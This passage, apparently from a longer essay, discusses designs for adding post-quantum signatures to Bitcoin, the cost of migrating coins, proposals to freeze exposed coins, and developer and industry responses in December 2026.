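| Add it to existing Taproot outputs | Owners keep Taproot's small, private spends | A soft fork disables spending by key alone for every Taproot coin |
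| Add it to a copy of Taproot with a new version number | Same, but the coins are recognisable | A soft fork disables spending by key alone for coins in the new outputs |
| Add it to BIP 360 outputs | Spends are slightly larger and reveal a script | Nothing more for those coins |

The first design is easy to adopt for wallets that already use Taproot, but anyone who relied on it would need the later soft fork. Poinsot argued in *In defense of a PQ output type* (April 2026) that the design would therefore make everyone who used the new signatures support freezing old coins. He did not think the network could agree on a freeze, and did not want the new signatures to wait for one.

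People who used the copy of Taproot would consent to the later change by using it. Heilman objected that the developers would still have to predict when a break was coming and persuade everyone else. Some wallets might also leave out the post-quantum branch, and nobody could tell from the ledger that it was missing until the soft fork locked their owners out. With BIP 360, people would use the branches every day and find out quickly if they didn't work.

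Corallo replied to Poinsot that an output type protects only the people who use it, and that few would choose one if they had to pay for a huge signature every time they spent from it. That is a fair criticism of outputs that accept only hash-based signatures, but not of Heilman's design, which uses the large signature only in an emergency.

### Moving the coins

Adding a new signature scheme protects nobody until holders move their coins. There are roughly 170 million unspent outputs. If owners combined many old outputs into each new one, each old output would use about 272 weight units, and moving them all would fill every block for about 80 days. Moving each output separately would use about 486 units per output and take around 143 days. If these moves used only a quarter of each block, leaving the rest for ordinary payments, they would take roughly 320 to 570 days.

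With only a month's warning, the network could move about 36 million outputs one by one, a fifth of the total. Owners would compete for space in blocks, and people with small savings would be the first to give up. But many outputs are left over from tokens and are hardly worth the fee to move. The earliest exposed outputs make up about 0.025% of all outputs but hold nearly 9% of all bitcoins. The most valuable outputs could move within days if their owners were ready.

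Getting their owners ready would take far longer. Olaoluwa Osuntokun, a Lightning developer, pointed out in a reply to Poinsot that many exchanges keep their keys in specialised security hardware. Amazon's version still had no direct support for Taproot signatures years after Taproot activated, and Amazon might be just as slow to add whatever scheme Bitcoin chooses. Milton and Shikhelman proposed preparing emergency measures within about two years while working on a full solution that would take about seven.

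### Why other people's coins matter

A holder could move her coins to a safe signature scheme on the first day and still lose most of their value. Wuille (2026) argued in *The limitations of cryptographic agility in Bitcoin* that her safety also depends on what other holders do, because fear of thieves taking millions of their coins would lower the price of hers too.

Suppose there are 20 million bitcoins worth $47,000 each, and the price falls by 1% for every 1% of all bitcoins that thieves steal and sell. Ben leaves 10 bitcoins exposed and a thief takes them, which costs him $470,000. The price falls by only 0.00005%, but that takes another $470,000 off the total value of everyone else's coins. Ben has no reason to count that second loss when he decides whether to move his coins, just as Hardin's herdsman ignores the grass his animal takes from others. If Ben is dead or has lost his keys,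 nobody counts even the first loss. The 1% figure is invented, but delay is a commons problem as long as thefts lower the price at all.

Wuille imagined a new signature scheme, FancySig, as small and convenient as today's. One camp fears that elliptic curves will fail and wants nearly everyone to switch, while the other distrusts the new mathematics and wants nearly everyone to keep the current scheme. Neither camp can protect itself by its own choice alone, because once many people use FancySig, bitcoin's value depends on both schemes being secure. Only disabling the old scheme would end the dependence on elliptic curves.

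Light, a pseudonymous developer, replied to Wuille that fewer than two dozen custodians hold about 2.5 million bitcoins, which thieves or governments might also seize, yet nobody proposes freezing those. This is a good point about consistency, but one forged signature would cast doubt on every exposed coin, whereas a theft from one exchange doesn't show that other exchanges' keys are unsafe.

Heilman argued for giving users a limited choice of schemes. He wants people to be able to bury a wallet's recovery phrase in a coffee can and spend the coins 75 years later. Users would have a cheap everyday scheme and an expensive backup that relies on different mathematics. If the everyday scheme broke, they would use the backup to move to a replacement. If that replacement proved weak because developers had chosen it in a hurry, they could use the backup again.

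He agreed with Wuille that a long menu of schemes would be a mistake. People would argue over which was best, wallets would have to support them all, and researchers would spend less time checking each one. The backup's high cost helps, because people will avoid using it unless they have to. Heilman's design protects a careful owner if either scheme fails, but not if other people's exposed coins cause the price to collapse.

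Erik Aronesty proposed requiring both kinds of signature for each payment, so that a thief would have to break both. With SHRINCS this would add only 64 bytes to a 548-byte signature. It would address the concerns of both of Wuille's camps, but only for coins that moved.

### Coins that never move

Lopp (2025) argued in *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin* that the network should make exposed coins unspendable before anyone with a quantum computer could take them. His example was James Howells, who accidentally threw away a hard drive holding the keys to 8,000 bitcoins. Lopp suspected that Howells would rather see the coins frozen forever than taken by a stranger. Thieves would also sell much of what they took, at the expense of everyone who still held bitcoin.

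That July, Lopp (2025), in *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, set out a schedule:

1. Three years after the network adopts BIP 360 or something similar, nodes would reject payments to old kinds of address.
2. Two years later, nodes would reject old signatures, and any coins that hadn't moved would freeze.
3. If research showed that it was possible, a later change would let owners recover frozen coins by proving that they knew the wallet's recovery phrase.

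The proposal later became BIP 361. Lopp expected the deadline to make people act, since in his experience most users procrastinate. He also stressed that the proposal was for a future in which people already agreed that the threat was real.

The main objection to freezing coins is that it is confiscation. Antoine Riard warned that it would set a precedent for taking people's coins without their consent whenever somebody could claim an emergency. He also denied that developers had any duty to support bitcoin's price. Light went further, arguing that people must be able to rely on the conditions that were valid when they locked up their coins. Poinsot shared many of Light's concerns about freezing but pointed out that Light's rule would forbid every soft fork, and that Bitcoin had already invalidated some scripts at least five times since Nakamoto left. He thought the test should be what users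 could reasonably expect.

Lopp's best reply is that absent owners lose their coins either way, so a freeze only determines whether a thief profits at everyone else's expense. His opponents can answer that this assumes an attack will come. Suppose Ana is in prison without access to her keys, and there is a 10% chance that thieves will break elliptic curves before her release. She would certainly lose her coins under a freeze, but would have a 90% chance of keeping them without one. Lopp's argument gets stronger as an attack becomes more certain, but there is also less time to carry out his plan.

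Tadge Dryja argued that if adopting new signatures started a countdown to disabling the old ones, people who wanted to keep the old ones would have a reason to block the new ones too. He preferred to wait for proof that somebody could break a key, and hoped that most people would then support freezing coins whose keys were visible. But a thief might hide the ability for as long as possible, as Lopp had warned, so the first proof could be a large theft.

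Corallo's main argument for disabling old signatures was that it would let owners recover their coins. Many wallets derive their keys from a recovery phrase through hash functions, so a thief who worked out one secret key would still not know the phrase. Nodes could require proof of the phrase, but this would help only if an ordinary signature were no longer enough to spend the coins. Lopp's third step would probably need a hard fork because it would allow payments that his second step had forbidden. A single upgrade that required both the proof and the old signature could be a soft fork, because it would only add a condition. Coins from Nakamoto's time would remain stuck, because wallets had no recovery phrases then.

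Hourglass, a draft included in Brink's (2026) map of post-quantum projects, would limit how fast anyone could spend the oldest exposed coins. If the limit were one output per block and each output held 50 bitcoins, thieves could take 7,200 bitcoins a day, 16 times the number of new coins issued daily, and would have them all in about eight months. A limit of one bitcoin per block would reduce that to 144 a day, and taking them all would last almost 33 years. Lopp objected that rival thieves would bid up fees until miners got most of the money. Those fees would help pay for mining, but they would be paid with coins stolen from their owners.

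Another idea is a tripwire, an output locked with a public key whose private key nobody should know. If somebody spent it, nodes would treat this as proof that the old signature scheme was broken and automatically disable it. But a thief would have good reason to steal other coins first and leave the tripwire alone. In August 2026 Riard proposed what he called "rough" ways around this problem.

Developers have suggested a two-stage payment for coins whose public keys are still hidden. Ana would first publish a hash that commits her to a payment, wait for it to enter a block, and then reveal her key and the payment. A thief who saw her key would be too late to make an earlier commitment. This could let owners spend these coins even after someone breaks the signature scheme, but it would not help with the 6.26 million bitcoins whose keys were already exposed.

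### The first week of December 2026

Until late 2026, most developers thought they had time. In March 2025 Lopp called quantum computing "far from a crisis", and in February 2026 Heilman wrote that he knew of no immediate threat to Bitcoin's signatures. SHRINCS had nevertheless reached a draft BIP by 19 November. Its designers said it still needed independent review and was not ready for use, according to CoinLab's *SHRINCS researchers publish draft post-quantum security analysis* (2026).

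On 2 December the US government warned that researchers had used AI to find weaknesses in existing cryptography. The National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026) adds that US agencies saw no immediate, widespread break. The next day, people who sold bitcoin for less than they had paid lost a total of about $4 billion, a one-day record.

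The price fell from about $60,000 in late November to about $47,000 on 8 December, which took roughly $260 billion off the value of all bitcoins. The fall may have had other causes too, but it fits Wuille's argument well. Nobody had reported a forged signature, and holders with hidden keys lost as much per coin as those with exposed keys.

On 3 December nine developers announced that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. Their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) promised drafts by the end of January 2027, covering a signature scheme, its use in Bitcoin's scripts and at least one new type of output. The developers knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. They signed as individuals and wrote that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users.

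The signatories include Wuille, Corallo and Poinsot, who had disagreed about disabling old signatures. They could sign the same statement because they promised only to add a signature scheme and left out the question of frozen coins, much as Poinsot had recommended in April.

On 5 December two AI companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

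They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether Bitcoin's curve is among them. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) rules out RSA-2048, which is widely used but relies on different mathematics from Bitcoin's curve. The assurance about US standards covers SLH-DSA but not SHRINCS, which isn't a US standard. The weaknesses would matter to SHRINCS only if they concerned hash functions or its own design.

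EconoTimes' *Vora Executive Urges Caution on Rushed Bitcoin Security Changes* (2026) reports that Eric Kason, a co-founder of the company Vora, said on 6 December that he had seen no evidence of a significant break and that rushed changes could introduce new weaknesses. But Christian Papathanasiou, a co-author of BIP 361, said that without new cryptography bitcoin would "effectively die", according to РБК's *В криптоиндустрии призвали ускорить обновление защиты биткоина* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. Kason's warning is a good reason to review changes carefully, but not to delay the drafts that need review.

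*Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reported on 7 December that Michael Saylor of Strategy had rejected a freeze. By contrast, the Bitcoin Security Consortium, whose nine members include BlackRock, Coinbase and Fidelity, pledged to fund, review and test the drafts for the new signatures, according to CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026). Olson's theory predicts that firms with so much at stake will pay. These firms also look after other people's coins, so their readiness to switch will matter as much as their money.

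*Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade as industry giants pledge support* (Shen, 2026) summarises a possible design that the developers had described by 8 December. The design uses a tree of scripts with SHRINCS as its main signature scheme, and offers P-521, another elliptic curve, to make adoption easier. P-521 has longer keys than Bitcoin's current curve, but a large enough quantum computer could break it too, so it could not replace SHRINCS.

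### From drafts to protected coins

A draft finished in January 2027 would still have to be reviewed, merged and activated. Taproot, which hardly anyone opposed, took 22 months from published specifications to activation. At that pace, a new scheme would take effect in late 2028. If the network also adopted Lopp's schedule, old signatures would stop working in about 2033.

An emergency could speed this up, but probably not to the pace of 2013, when miners could go back to older software that worked. If elliptic curves fail, Bitcoin will have no older signature scheme to return to, and every holder will have to move their own coins.
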